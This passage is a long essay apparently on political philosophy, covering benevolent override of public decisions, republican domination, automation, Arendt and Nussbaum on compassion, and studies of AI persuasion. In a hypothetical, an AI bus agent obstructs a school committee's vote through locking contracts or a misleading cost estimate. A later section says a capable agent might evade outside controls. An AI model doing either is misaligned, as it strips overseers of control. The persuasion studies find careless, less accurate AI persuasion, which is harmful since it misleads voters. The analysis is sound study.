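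Control in this sense requires that citizens have equal influence over who makes the laws, which roughly means equal votes in competitive elections. Individuals and groups must also be able to contest public decisions, or the majority will dominate everyone else. And lawmakers must rely on reasons all citizens can accept, because otherwise they may bargain their way to a result the electorate as a whole never wanted. Citizens don't have to deliberate about every decision themselves.

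Officials still need discretion to apply the laws, and discretion gives them power over particular people. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, find four conditions in Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012) that are meant to keep this power from dominating anyone:

- people can contest the decision, and the law punishes abuse;
- the official is trustworthy by local standards;
- citizens have equal influence over the laws that constrain the official;
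- those laws rest on reasons that everyone can accept.

Someone who loses under these conditions can attribute the loss to "tough luck" instead of a hostile will. Boston only partly met the conditions, because voters did not choose the School Committee and a single household had little chance of changing its child's school hours.

A benevolent override fails the same test by design, because it takes effect even if citizens have used their influence to reject it. Rost draws this conclusion even for a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor whose actions citizens cannot effectively contest.

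### Whether automation makes people freer

Sparks and Jayaram nevertheless argue that republicans should welcome much automation. They doubt that Pettit's four conditions make discretion harmless. In many places, police may search someone on "reasonable suspicion". Even if citizens adopted that standard fairly and courts heard complaints about it, the words are vague and courts often defer to the officer. Someone the police stop in the street therefore depends on one officer's judgement, whether or not that officer means well.

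Sparks and Jayaram argue that an automated system removes this dependence because it has no will or intentions, and so cannot be the agent that domination requires. It applies its rules the same way to everyone, so people can predict its decisions if the rules are public, and nobody has to win its favor. They regard automation as a more complete form of the rule of law, which republicans already prefer to the rule of officials.

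One objection is that software transmits the will of whoever designs or commissions it. They answer that this would still be an improvement, because a designer who sets general rules in advance has less power over any particular person than an official who decides case by case. They quote the republican philosopher Frank Lovett, who observes that even a subordinate group gains something when the powerful have to follow public rules, since its members then know where they stand.

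This answer is less convincing when one person controls the rules for everybody. Suppose 50 caseworkers each decide 200 benefit claims a year, and a program takes over all 10,000. No caseworker can now refuse a claimant out of spite. But a manager who adjusts the program's threshold can affect fifty times as many people as any caseworker could, and may do so without meeting any of them. Whether claimants have become freer depends on whether they can see and challenge the adjustment.

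Sparks and Jayaram largely accept this. They say that a bank's loan algorithm would encode the bankers' interests if customers had no influence over the bank and could not contest its decisions. A public system avoids the problem if the people's representatives adopt it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it considers only factors that everyone can accept. An appeal to a human official would bring some discretion back, so they suggest that governments might automate appeals as well.

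These conditions greatly limit how far the argument can support override. Sparks and Jayaram defend the automatic administration of laws that the public controls. A system that imposed a timetable the public had rejected would lose the feature that was supposed to make it a tool of public purposes. The same software could make Bostonians freer by carrying out the School Committee's policy without favouritism, but less free by replacing that policy, even with a better one.

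### Who is entitled to the power

Automation can also give power to people who had none. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, point out that outside specialists often make policy choices when they design a system, although nobody has authorised them to. With the risk-scoring program COMPAS, a private company gained influence over detention that had belonged to the state. Stone and Mittelstadt don't think every automated decision needs fresh authorisation. An insurer that already has the right to set premiums may use software to set them. They are concerned with new relations of power, in which either the parties or the kind of power has changed.

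Lazar distinguishes between who holds power, how they use it and what they use it for. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how a decider uses power, and good aims concern what it is used for. Neither shows that this decider is entitled to hold power. Estlund similarly denies that expertise makes anyone the boss.

Stone and Mittelstadt allow that an illegitimate power may sometimes do something justified. Apartheid South Africa had no right to govern, but it was right to enforce its law against murder. They use "legitimacy" to mean the right to hold power, so on their view a justified act can leave unresolved the complaint that whoever acted had no such right. The same might be true of an emergency override. Officials who imposed the relief plan that prevented a famine might have done the right thing, and the public could still demand to know who had put them in charge.

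Consent could supply the entitlement, but only if people give it voluntarily and know what they are agreeing to. People often don't know that a system is assessing them, and a defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use one. Poorer people usually have fewer alternatives, so a system that depended on consent would most often be illegitimate for them. Stone and Mittelstadt also doubt that public reason can settle detailed questions of design. Reasonable people disagree, for example, about how many harmless defendants a court should detain to avoid releasing a single dangerous one. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation because it gives people equal influence even when they continue to disagree.

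They add that people become reluctant to question an institution once it is part of daily life. This reluctance would probably be stronger with a benevolent system than with a bad one, since few people look for faults in something that treats them well.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Another objection to Sparks and Jayaram is that domination may not require a dominator. The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke imagines an armed mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower a man as easily as a woman, but the authorities would effectively punish him only for attacking the man. Gädeke concludes that only the woman is dominated, because laws and customs give her a lower standing. If Gädeke is right, replacing officials with software doesn't necessarily reduce domination.

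Sparks and Jayaram reply by appealing to equality. Unlike an official, who can twist a rule for his own ends, a program never acts in bad faith, and its designers can limit it to relevant factors. Kolodny's account of hierarchy also implies that a program cannot be anyone's social superior. This argument works well when the rules are fair. But when the rules place a group below others, a program will apply them without exception, whereas some human officials would have quietly declined to enforce them.

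They are less sure about another loss. Most people would feel uneasy if a machine sentenced them to prison, even if the sentence was just. One explanation is that human officials live under the laws they apply, or at least could have been in the defendant's place. Sparks and Jayaram find this insufficient, since judges rarely come before a court themselves, and a society could choose lifelong rulers by lottery without becoming a democracy. They suggest that the defendant loses the ability to judge her judge. She can blame or resent an official who treats her badly, and the official may feel it. She can criticise a program, but blaming it makes no sense. Blaming the designer is a poor substitute because he is further from the decision and can more easily say that he didn't foresee it.

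Tasioulas makes a similar point about judges in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*. He thinks that the rule of law exists mainly to respect people's capacity to weigh reasons and act on them, and that a correct verdict is only part of this. He still takes the case for automation seriously. In one American study of randomly assigned asylum applications, one judge admitted 5% of applicants while another admitted 88%. An algorithm would at least give the same answer to identical applications.

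He borrows Plato's contrast between two kinds of doctor. The doctor who treats slaves works by trial and error, prescribes without explanation and hurries on. The doctor who treats free citizens learns from his patients, explains the illness to them and prescribes nothing until they agree. Even if both doctors cured everyone, only the second would treat his patients as partners.

In Tasioulas's view, a human judge can commit herself to the law, decide a case because of it, and answer to the litigant for her decision. Judge and litigant each use their reason to follow the same rules, and he values this reciprocity for its own sake. A machine that reaches the results the law requires cannot provide this reciprocity. The people who built it are answerable in a more general way, but none of them made the decision in this case or takes responsibility for it.

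Tasioulas cites a psychologist's report that offenders preferred a human judge to an algorithm even when they knew the human might make more mistakes. The preference is suggestive, but it doesn't show how many mistakes are worth accepting. An asylum seeker with the 5% judge might gladly give up some reciprocity for consistency. Tasioulas himself says the overall verdict has to be reached case by case.

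### When the system makes plans

The claim that software has no will was fairly safe for a red-light camera but is less safe for an AI agent, a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using other software.

Pettit's definition of an agent is easy to apply to machines, although his examples are people and groups. He defines an agent as something that can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by how it represents them. Some agents work out new plans, such as a local council trying to reduce dangers to the public. Others only follow ready-made plans, such as a team of lifeguards with a fixed drill for each kind of emergency. In his view, both kinds can dominate people. The lifeguards would do so if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

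A program that checks incomes against a limit might count as the same kind of agent as the lifeguards, which would weaken the argument for automation even for simple systems. The best reply is probably that such a program isn't aware of its power over anyone, and Pettit thinks a dominator must be aware of its power.

Suppose a city asks an AI agent to run its school buses and let teenagers sleep as late as possible. The School Committee then votes to restore the old hours. The agent could carry out the vote, or it could renew bus contracts that make the old hours unaffordable or give the committee a cost estimate that omits the cheapest option. The contracts would remove an option and the estimate would misrepresent one, so both are interference on Pettit's definition. If the agent's plan relied on the contracts being too expensive to cancel, the plan would also represent the agent's own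 power. Philosophers may doubt that this amounts to awareness or a will, but the committee would have lost control of its buses whether or not it does.

An agent's power to interfere matters as well as its conduct. Pettit distinguishes an agent that already has this power from the mere possibility that some agent might acquire it. A model that can only draw up timetables might acquire the power but does not yet have it. Once the city lets it sign contracts, it has power over families, however well it behaves. The distinction is harder to draw for an agent that could gain that power by itself.

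Several agents may also hold power together. Pettit describes a café full of hostile racists, who dominate a customer if each knows the others would back him in driving her out. Copies of one model working in different city departments might meet this condition more easily than strangers in a café, if each could predict what the others would do.

Sparks and Jayaram concede in a footnote that people could fittingly blame a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, a case they considered remote in 2022. Such an AI would help with the unease about having nobody to blame, and perhaps with Tasioulas's demand for an answerable judge. But if it had enough of a will to answer for its decisions, it would also have enough to dominate people. Advanced AI could therefore gain the answerability that people miss in simpler machines but lose the main republican advantage of automation.

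### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally puts supporting human oversight above the model's broader ethical judgement when the two conflict. Claude may object and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not deceive or sabotage its overseers or try to escape their control. Anthropic wants this to hold even when Claude is confident that it is right, because imperfect training could leave a model with bad values that it doesn't recognise. The company accepts that the rule may sometimes stop a model from doing good.

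Anthropic also tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. Claude should consider whether people are seeking the power openly and by a fair process, and whether courts, elections or a free press can check it. If Claude is persuaded that helping someone gain outsized power would be good, it should suspect manipulation or a fault in its reasoning.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in late 2025, relies more on a chain of command. A model should pursue only goals that follow from the instructions it has properly received, and OpenAI's rules rank above those of businesses and users. The model should not adopt aims such as avoiding shutdown, or take it upon itself to enforce law or morality. OpenAI also says that humanity should control how AI is used, and that it will not allow people to use its models to erode participation in civic processes.

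Both sets of rules would forbid the bus agent to obstruct the committee's vote, but they give less guidance when officials want the override. If a mayor told the agent to impose the timetable without asking the committee, a model following the chain of command might treat this as an ordinary customer instruction. A model that had to assess the mayor's legitimacy would need to decide which public process counted, and in Boston even well-informed people could have disagreed about that.

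### Goodwill and outside control

These documents describe the companies' aims, which training may not fully achieve. Even a model that followed them perfectly would raise Pettit's question about the kindly master, because its restraint would depend on its own disposition.

Pettit discusses a similar problem with officials, who may respect limits either because a constitution upheld by citizens forces them to or because they think they should. He thinks only the first protects people from domination. His example is Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Even if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted the power the law gave him over his wife, he would still have it. Similarly, making a model less likely to resist correction, say from one time in a thousand to one in a million, would reduce the danger without removing the power.

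One might answer that Torvald can change his mind, while a trained model cannot decide to have different values. Pettit has argued that only external checks can contain domination, but he includes checks that keep the powerful person from seriously considering interference. Training comes from outside the model and might have this effect. If interference were unthinkable for a system, it is doubtful that the system could still interfere at will.

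Training shapes a model from outside, as upbringing shapes a slave master, but a gentle upbringing doesn't free the master's slaves. They have no say in what he learned and no remedy if the lesson fails. Training would count as public control only if people could check that it had worked and correct it if it hadn't. Tests can provide part of this, but a model might behave well in every test and differently in a situation nobody thought to try.

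Outside control has limits too. A city can withhold the password for signing contracts, require the committee's approval before new hours take effect, and keep the ability to switch the agent off. These measures limit the agent's power without relying on its goodwill. But a very capable agent might find a way around them if it were inclined to resist, so the city would still want a model that accepted correction. Elections similarly work badly when the losers are looking for a way to stay in office. Still, a government's promise to leave when asked would not be a good reason to abolish elections, and an agent's willingness to accept correction is not a good reason to give up outside control.

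An agent that perfectly obeyed its developer would also put families under the developer's power, because Anthropic and OpenAI write their own rules and can revise them. Parents don't gain control over the bus agent just because a company's engineers can shut it down. They would have some control if the School Committee could refuse an update, cancel the agent's access and run the buses without it, and if parents could vote the committee out.

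## Compassion as a ground for political action

Keeping a decider under outside control takes time, because committees have to meet and people have to persuade one another. Someone watching others suffer may feel that a decent person would skip all this and act. In *On Revolution* (1963), the political theorist Hannah Arendt argued that this feeling is a dangerous basis for politics. She considered compassion the noblest form of passion, but she blamed attempts to govern by it for much of the violence of the French Revolution. Her argument is relevant to benevolent overrides because people usually defend them by pointing to the suffering they would end.

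### Closing the distance between people

Arendt defines compassion as being stricken by another person's suffering "as though it were contagious". Someone can suffer with one person in this way, but not with a class or a nation. Her examples come from fiction. In Dostoevsky's story of the Grand Inquisitor, the Inquisitor defends his rule over the weak at length, and Jesus listens in silence and then kisses him. In Melville's *Billy Budd*, an innocent sailor with a stammer cannot answer a false accusation, so he strikes his accuser dead. Jesus and the sailor both respond without arguing, and Arendt thinks people moved by compassion or pure goodness do the same.

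Arendt thinks politics requires some distance between people. Two neighbours who disagree about a road have the road between them, as something they can both look at and discuss. Compassion removes that distance, because the compassionate person attends only to the sufferer. Usually this has no political effect. But when compassionate people try to change the world, Arendt expects them to avoid the "drawn-out wearisome processes of persuasion, negotiation, and compromise" and to demand swift, direct action, which for her means violence.

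A man who has just carried a starving child into a clinic will understandably be impatient if he has to wait for a budget committee to meet. Arendt answers that law and politics consist of slow processes like this one, so anyone who skips them has stopped acting politically, however much good he hopes to do.

She distinguishes compassion from pity, which means being sorry for people "without being touched in the flesh". People can feel pity from a distance, so one person can pity millions at once. But people can enjoy pity for its own sake, which tempts them to glorify the suffering that arouses it, and someone who prides himself on his pity needs other people to stay unfortunate.

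Arendt's alternative to pity is *solidarity*. People act from solidarity when they deliberately and rather coolly join with the oppressed for the sake of an idea such as human dignity. It extends to the rich and strong as well as the poor and weak. Suppose a landlord evicts a family. A neighbour who weeps with the mother feels compassion, and a columnist who writes movingly about the wretched poor without asking what they want feels pity. Tenants and homeowners who together demand a fair hearing for everyone facing eviction act from solidarity.

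### The French Revolution and the American one

The French revolutionaries began by demanding freedom from tyranny, but the fall of the monarchy did little for the poor. When Robespierre and the Jacobins took power, the aim of the revolution became the people's happiness. Robespierre believed that compassion could unite the nation if those who were not suffering felt it for those who were. Arendt thinks that even if his compassion was genuine, it turned into pity once he directed it at a suffering multitude instead of particular people.

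Compassion for the poor changed what the revolutionaries meant by "the people". Citizens who hold different opinions can exchange them and reach a compromise, but hungry people all want bread, so the revolutionaries could plausibly treat them as one body with one will. Anyone who disagreed then looked like an enemy of that body. The law also came to seem heartless, because it applied the same rules to people who slept in palaces and people who slept under bridges. One district of Paris petitioned the national assembly to be inhuman out of love for humanity, as a kind surgeon cuts off a gangrened limb. Arendt concludes that pity, when people treat it as the source of virtue, has a "greater capacity for cruelty than cruelty itself".

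The American founders, by contrast, kept to civil law and built lasting institutions. For them "the people" meant a multitude with many opinions, and James Madison expected parties and factions to last as long as human reason remained fallible. Arendt attributes this only partly to wisdom. Poor white Americans worked hard but were seldom destitute, so the founders never had to govern in front of a starving crowd. She adds that the country's prosperity may have depended heavily on slavery. In the mid-eighteenth century, about 400,000 Black people and 1.85 million white people lived there. Slavery troubled Jefferson and others because it contradicted the freedom they were founding, not because they felt pity for the slaves or solidarity with them.

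The comparison between the French and American revolutions is weak evidence that compassion caused the Terror. France was at war with almost all its neighbours, and Arendt herself traces part of the violence to the king's broken promises. The two revolutions differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of compassion. The American case also shows how much patient deliberation can leave out, since men who prized the exchange of opinion between equals did not count slaves among those equals. More compassion might not have corrected this, because European visitors who were moved by poverty at home overlooked slavery too.

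### Compassion as a judgement

In *Compassion & terror*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum explains this blindness better than Arendt does. She argues that compassion consists largely of thoughts. People who feel it judge that someone is in a seriously bad situation, that the sufferer does not fully deserve it, and that the sufferer matters to their own lives and aims. Thinking that the same thing could happen to them also helps, though Nussbaum does not consider this strictly necessary.

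Each judgement that compassion depends on can be wrong. People who believe the poor are poor because they are lazy feel no compassion for them. People who see nothing unjust in subordinating a group will not see its situation as bad. Most people's circle of concern is also small. Adam Smith imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. He makes some melancholy remarks and sleeps soundly, but he would lie awake all night if he knew he would lose his little finger the next day.

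If compassion depends on judgements, people can argue about it and correct it. In *Compassion: The Philosophical Debate*, a chapter of her book *Upheavals of Thought*, Nussbaum complains that judges and lawyers call compassion irrational without saying what they mean. They might mean that it involves no thought, which she considers untenable, or that its thoughts are false, as the ancient Stoics believed. The Stoics held that hunger, exile and bereavement do no real harm to a good person, a view few modern critics of compassion would accept.

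Nussbaum's disagreement with Arendt is partly verbal. Arendt reserves the word "compassion" for an immediate response to one person, and much of what Nussbaum calls compassion would count as pity or solidarity in Arendt's terms. But they also disagree about whether public life can do without such feelings. Nussbaum argues that respect for equal human dignity can't replace them, though it seems more even-handed, because people can respect others' dignity and still be indifferent to how they live. The Stoic Seneca told masters not to beat their slaves, yet he could ask what harm slavery itself did to a man whose soul was free. She also borrows Aristotle's objection to Plato's ideal city, that if citizens were to care equally for every child, nobody would care very much for any of them.

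Nussbaum therefore wants to keep compassion but educate it, a position she sums up as "Compassion within the limits of respect". In *Compassion and Public Life* she calls compassion an "admittedly fallible and imperfect motive".

This answers the charge that compassion is thoughtless, but compassion can still be impatient with deliberation. Someone can judge correctly that a famine is serious and undeserved and still regard every meeting about it as an obstacle. Her account also allows a less obvious kind of override, because the person who feels compassion decides how bad the situation is and need not accept the sufferer's own estimate. This is reasonable when the sufferer has lost the power to think. But an official might feel sincerely sorry for a parent and still replace her view of what her family needs with his own, without asking her, as respect would require.

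### Feelings that nobody can check

In *Within the heart's darkness*, Degerman argues that critics have misread Arendt as an enemy of emotion. She didn't think the American founders had used reason to master their compassion, and she wrote that describing the concentration camps without anger would mean condoning them. On Degerman's reading, she distrusted any politics that depends on knowing what other people feel.

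Arendt often described the heart as a dark place, meaning that nobody, including its owner, can see into it with certainty. Degerman imagines someone who reads about a rich candidate for office and feels a lump in his stomach and heat in his cheeks. Socialist friends might say he resents an injustice, while libertarian friends might say he is envious. Talking can settle what to call the feeling, but it cannot show the feeling to anyone.

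Other people cannot verify that someone feels compassion, but this matters little until they treat the feeling as a qualification for taking part in politics. French revolutionaries wept at public events and dressed simply to prove their pity, but a hypocrite could do the same. They began to look for hypocrites, and since no display of feeling could prove sincerity, the search had no natural end. Courage does not cause this problem, because a frightened woman who stands firm is courageous, and onlookers can judge what she does without knowing how she feels. Degerman thinks solidarity works the same way. Compassion may lead someone to it, but other people judge her solidarity by her actions.

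He raises a similar worry about Nussbaum's later proposal, in *Political Emotions* (2013), that democracies should cultivate love among their citizens. If love became a political virtue, people would have a reason to fake it, and a model citizen who loved only her family might seem deficient. This objection is strong against a state that penalises people for their feelings, but much weaker against a school that teaches children to imagine how strangers live.

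Degerman also defends Arendt's remark about cruelty against the political theorist George Kateb, who called it "bizarre, aberrant". According to Degerman, Arendt was speaking only about the French Revolution, in which the people accused of lacking pity had been passive while those who claimed to feel it killed thousands. But this comparison leaves out people who died of want because comfortable people did nothing. Those deaths are harder to count because nobody ordered them.

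### Whether hunger belongs in politics

Arendt thinks that political means cannot cure poverty, and that every revolution that has tried has ended in terror. She writes that the needs of the poor were "matters of administration, to be put into the hands of experts". She admires Lenin's formula for the aims of the Russian Revolution, "Electrification plus soviets", because it left the problem of poverty to technology and freedom to the soviets, the councils in which citizens governed themselves. She regrets that he soon gave both tasks to his party.

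As Degerman notes, Arendt's idea of "the social" includes many of the main questions of present-day politics. One is who should receive benefits and who should pay for them, which is partly a dispute about values that experts cannot settle. Politics has also done more against hunger than Arendt allows, if Sen was right that elections and a free press help prevent famine.

Long discussion is also harder for people who are hungry. Arendt was aware of this, and quotes John Adams's description of a poor man in a crowd, whom nobody blames or reproaches because "he is only not seen". Adams thought that constant work shut most people out of public affairs. If poverty keeps people out of the discussion, leaving it off the agenda until everyone can take part will keep them out for longer.

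This makes Arendt difficult to use against automated welfare systems. She objects to people who set politics aside in the name of suffering, but she also treats the relief of suffering as a matter for administration rather than politics. If feeding people is administration, software that does it well does not override public deliberation. Anyone who objects that the software bypasses the public has to disagree with Arendt and hold that the public is entitled to decide how to share food.

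### A decider that feels nothing

According to *Pity and compassion as social virtues*, both feelings involve appreciating someone's suffering, being distressed by it, and being moved to help if possible. An automated relief system might have something like the first and last of these without the distress. It could find the hungriest households and send them food even if their hunger didn't distress it.

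Several of Arendt's worries then disappear, because such a system cannot be stricken by another person's suffering or take pleasure in its own pity. Nussbaum's argument about motives is also much weaker, because software does not need to care about distant people to help them. The officials and taxpayers who choose which regions the system covers would still need a motive, and they might forget distant people as easily as Smith's European.

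Defending an override by calling the system benevolent could easily revive the search for hidden motives, because it invites people to ask what the system is really trying to do. A warm tone in its messages would no more prove good motives than tears did in Paris. Testing the system would give better evidence of its motives than anyone had of Robespierre's, but not proof. It is safer to base the system's authority on things people can observe, such as published rules and a record of what it sent to whom.

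Impatience with deliberation doesn't depend on feeling. If designers tell a system to minimise deaths and give no value to consultation, it will count the deaths that occur during each day of discussion but no benefit from the discussion itself. It will always recommend cutting the discussion short, for the same reason a compassionate person would. The designers could give consultation a value, but they would then have to state how many lives a day of discussion is worth, and few would want to publish that figure.

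An automated system can also treat people as a mass. Arendt criticised both the Grand Inquisitor and Robespierre for merging particular sufferers into one suffering people, and a formula sorts people into categories by design. Sorting people this way is not objectionable in itself, since solidarity also relies on general ideas. A formula could even express solidarity if the people it covered had agreed on it together as equals. But when officials impose it on people whose only role is to be in need, the relationship is much like pity, even if nobody feels anything.

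New Humanist's *Cosmopolitan emotions* recounts Rousseau's claim that kings feel no compassion for their subjects because they count on never being human. Nussbaum disagrees in part, since she thinks people can coherently imagine an invulnerable god who has compassion for mortals. But she also thinks that human beings grasp how serious a misfortune is by imagining it as their own, and that compassion requires "surrendering omnipotence" (quoted in *Compassion and the moral emotions (Nussbaum)*, 2021). A machine that cannot go hungry needs another way to learn what hunger is like for a particular family, most obviously by asking them.

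### Food now or a council first

Suppose a harvest fails in three villages, and a relief agency has enough grain to last until the next harvest, 60 days away. The agency has promised to let a council of villagers agree on the shares, but the council needs ten days to decide. The agency also has a formula that could divide the grain today. If no food arrives, four people will die each day. If the agency uses the formula, one person will die each day, because the formula relies on an old census and sends too little grain to a village that has taken in displaced families. The council knows about these families, and nobody would die under its shares.

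| What the agency does | Deaths over 60 days |
|---|---|
| Uses the formula throughout | 60 |
| Sends nothing until the council decides | 40 |
| Uses the formula for ten days, then the council's shares | 10 |

With these numbers, the quickest decision leads to the most deaths if the agency keeps to it all season. If the formula's errors caused fewer than two deaths every three days, using it all season would save more people than waiting. But starting with the formula and then switching to the council's shares is better than either, as long as the formula is better than sending nothing and the council's shares are better than the formula.

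Urgency therefore justifies much less than it first appears to. It justifies sending grain without the council's agreement, but only the ten days' supply that people would need to eat before the council could decide. The agency would go further than the emergency required if it signed delivery contracts for the whole season on the first day, even if it acted out of concern for the villagers.

The council might also do worse than the formula. Suppose two people die each day under the council's shares for the remaining 50 days. If the formula is used for ten days and the council's shares after that, 110 people die, compared with 60 under the formula alone. What the agency may do depends partly on why the council's shares are worse. If the council has misjudged how much grain a family needs, the agency should show it the figures, and most councils would change their minds. If the council gives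 the displaced families less because they are outsiders, it denies their equality, and the agency has a strong case for guaranteeing everyone a minimum ration and letting the council divide only the rest.

The case is harder if the council gives extra grain to the people who will plant the next crop, accepting some deaths now to prevent more later. The agency can check the crop forecast, but it and the villagers may still disagree about how much a probable death next year should count against a certain one this month. An instrumentalist who was sure of the answer would override the council. Someone who values equal say might accept the council's decision as long as nobody fell below the minimum.

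The council may not speak for everyone, either. Arendt thought the best councils were made up of those who cared enough to come, but in a famine people may stay away because they are too weak to walk. A formula that counts every household would at least include them, so the council should have the agency's list when it meets. Arendt also observed that workers' councils were bad at running factories, because workers had chosen their members for qualities such as integrity and courage. By the same reasoning, the agency should probably keep running the lorries and let the villagers decide the shares.

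So far the agency has been giving away its own grain, which requires little coercion beyond guarding the stores. If it instead ordered one village to hand over its reserves to feed another, it would need the right to give that order, and good intentions would not give it that right. For the first ten days, it could argue that people would die before any council met. After that, it would have to argue that its formula divided the grain better than the villagers would, and the villagers would be able to dispute that.

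## Persuading the public instead of overriding it

A relief agency with better figures than the villagers can show them the figures before deciding anything for them. Any decision-maker who is right can try the same, and if the public is persuaded, nobody has to override it. Arendt counted persuasion among the slow processes that make up politics. But people can agree for bad reasons, and AI systems now change people's minds in text conversations more effectively than expert human persuaders do.

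### Reaching understanding and getting one's way

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas distinguished two ways of using speech to influence people. In *communicative action*, people coordinate what they do by reaching an understanding. A speaker claims that what she says is true, that it is right by standards the listener could share, and that she means it. The listener may challenge any of these claims, and the speaker must be ready to give reasons and change her mind. In *strategic action*, the speaker treats the listener's response as a means to her own success. She may do this openly, by making an offer or a threat, or secretly, by pretending to seek an understanding.

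Suppose a school official tells parents that later start times help teenagers sleep. When a parent objects that the research covers only suburban schools, the official checks and withdraws the claim. The official and the parent are reaching an understanding. Another official tests a dozen messages and chooses the sleep research because it persuaded the most parents. He is acting strategically, even if the research is sound.

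The option of an override also affects public discussion. If officials will impose the timetable whatever parents say, they are only announcing it when they hold a meeting to discuss it. Boston's superintendent came close to this when he called ten more meetings while insisting that the city would keep to its policy. A decision-maker that could override the public can still argue honestly, but only if it tells people about the override and would drop the plan if it heard a good enough objection.

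Monti doubts that chatbots can take part in communicative action. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots adapt to what users write but cannot reflect on norms and change course because of them. They therefore influence people's decisions without the reciprocity that Habermas requires. People also learn from books without this reciprocity, but a chatbot, unlike a book, can notice which sentence a reader resisted and try another.

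Habermas's distinction depends on what a speaker is trying to do, which is hard to establish for software. The philosopher Michael Klenk's account of manipulation is easier to apply. In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), he argues that a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. Manipulation need not involve lies or secrecy. A father who makes his daughter feel guilty until she visits may be manipulating her even if she sees what he is doing. By the same standard, the official who tested a dozen messages manipulates parents if he would have been just as willing to use a message that told them nothing relevant.

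Klenk's account may be too broad, since it also applies to a charity that prints its leaflet in a cheerful colour without considering whether the colour helps people see reasons. But it can be used to test a persuasive AI system by asking whether its designers chose its methods because they help people see reasons or only because they persuade.

### What makes an AI system persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated political statements, discussed the issue by text with one of 19 language models, and rated the statements again. The researchers told the models to argue for a position from a politically balanced list of 707. They measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' ratings and those of a control group that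 had no persuasive conversation, on a 100-point scale.

GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more by talking with them than by showing them a 200-word message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

Using personal information to tailor AI's arguments to each person, a tactic many people fear, made them less than half a point more persuasive on average. Model size mattered somewhat more, adding about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. The most effective of eight strategies was to present facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

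This is encouraging only if the claims are accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web access check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on providing information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate.

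The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its claims became less accurate, but it did not become significantly more persuasive. More likely, producing many claims makes models both more persuasive and more prone to mistakes.

That is close to what Klenk means by carelessness. The clearest case is a training method in which a second model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, this model chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 drafts. The method does not test whether a reply gives the listener a reason. It made freely available models 2.3 points more persuasive and cut their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It also made a small model at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so local campaigns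 could use the method, not only governments.

### Debaters, canvassers and machines

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours, and the best could win £1,000.

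| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | Further points by which AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

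The AI systems' advantage came from their speed. They wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI systems to human length and speed, they did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and their checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take 74 minutes, but the conversations typically lasted 14. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. Whether they suspected their partner of making things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

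The AI's advantage also held for donations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while an AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again five to ten months later, the shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by people was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the canvassers nor the AI system had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

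The researchers had also paid strangers to have a political conversation by text, which few voters would do unprompted, and each participant heard only one side. In *This House Debates AI*, an open model called Llama 3.1 faced 20 experienced debaters in 100 formal debates, where an opponent could answer every argument before independent raters chose a winner. The model won 51.2% of the debates. It is much older than the models in the 2026 experiments, so this result doesn't show how far an opponent's replies would reduce a current system's advantage.

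### Consent to a much better persuader

In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders. People are probably harder to persuade about their own losses than about national policy. But if AI persuaded 48% of the losers in the earlier plan with 40 winners and 60 losers, and all the winners still supported it, the plan would pass by 69 votes to 31. Each loser would still lose 5 units, including the 29 who changed their minds.

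The public's consent is not worthless just because the persuader is more skilled. A surgeon knows far more than her patient and could probably out-argue him, but his agreement still gives her permission to operate. It counts because she must tell him about the risks and the alternatives, the law can punish her if she deceives him, and he can ask other surgeons, who can expose a bad argument even if he cannot.

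The 29 voters may have no such protection. If the system could have won a majority against the plan just as easily, the result depends mainly on who was running the system and is weak evidence about the plan. The 2025 experiments suggest that this is a realistic possibility, since models moved people towards positions from across the political spectrum.

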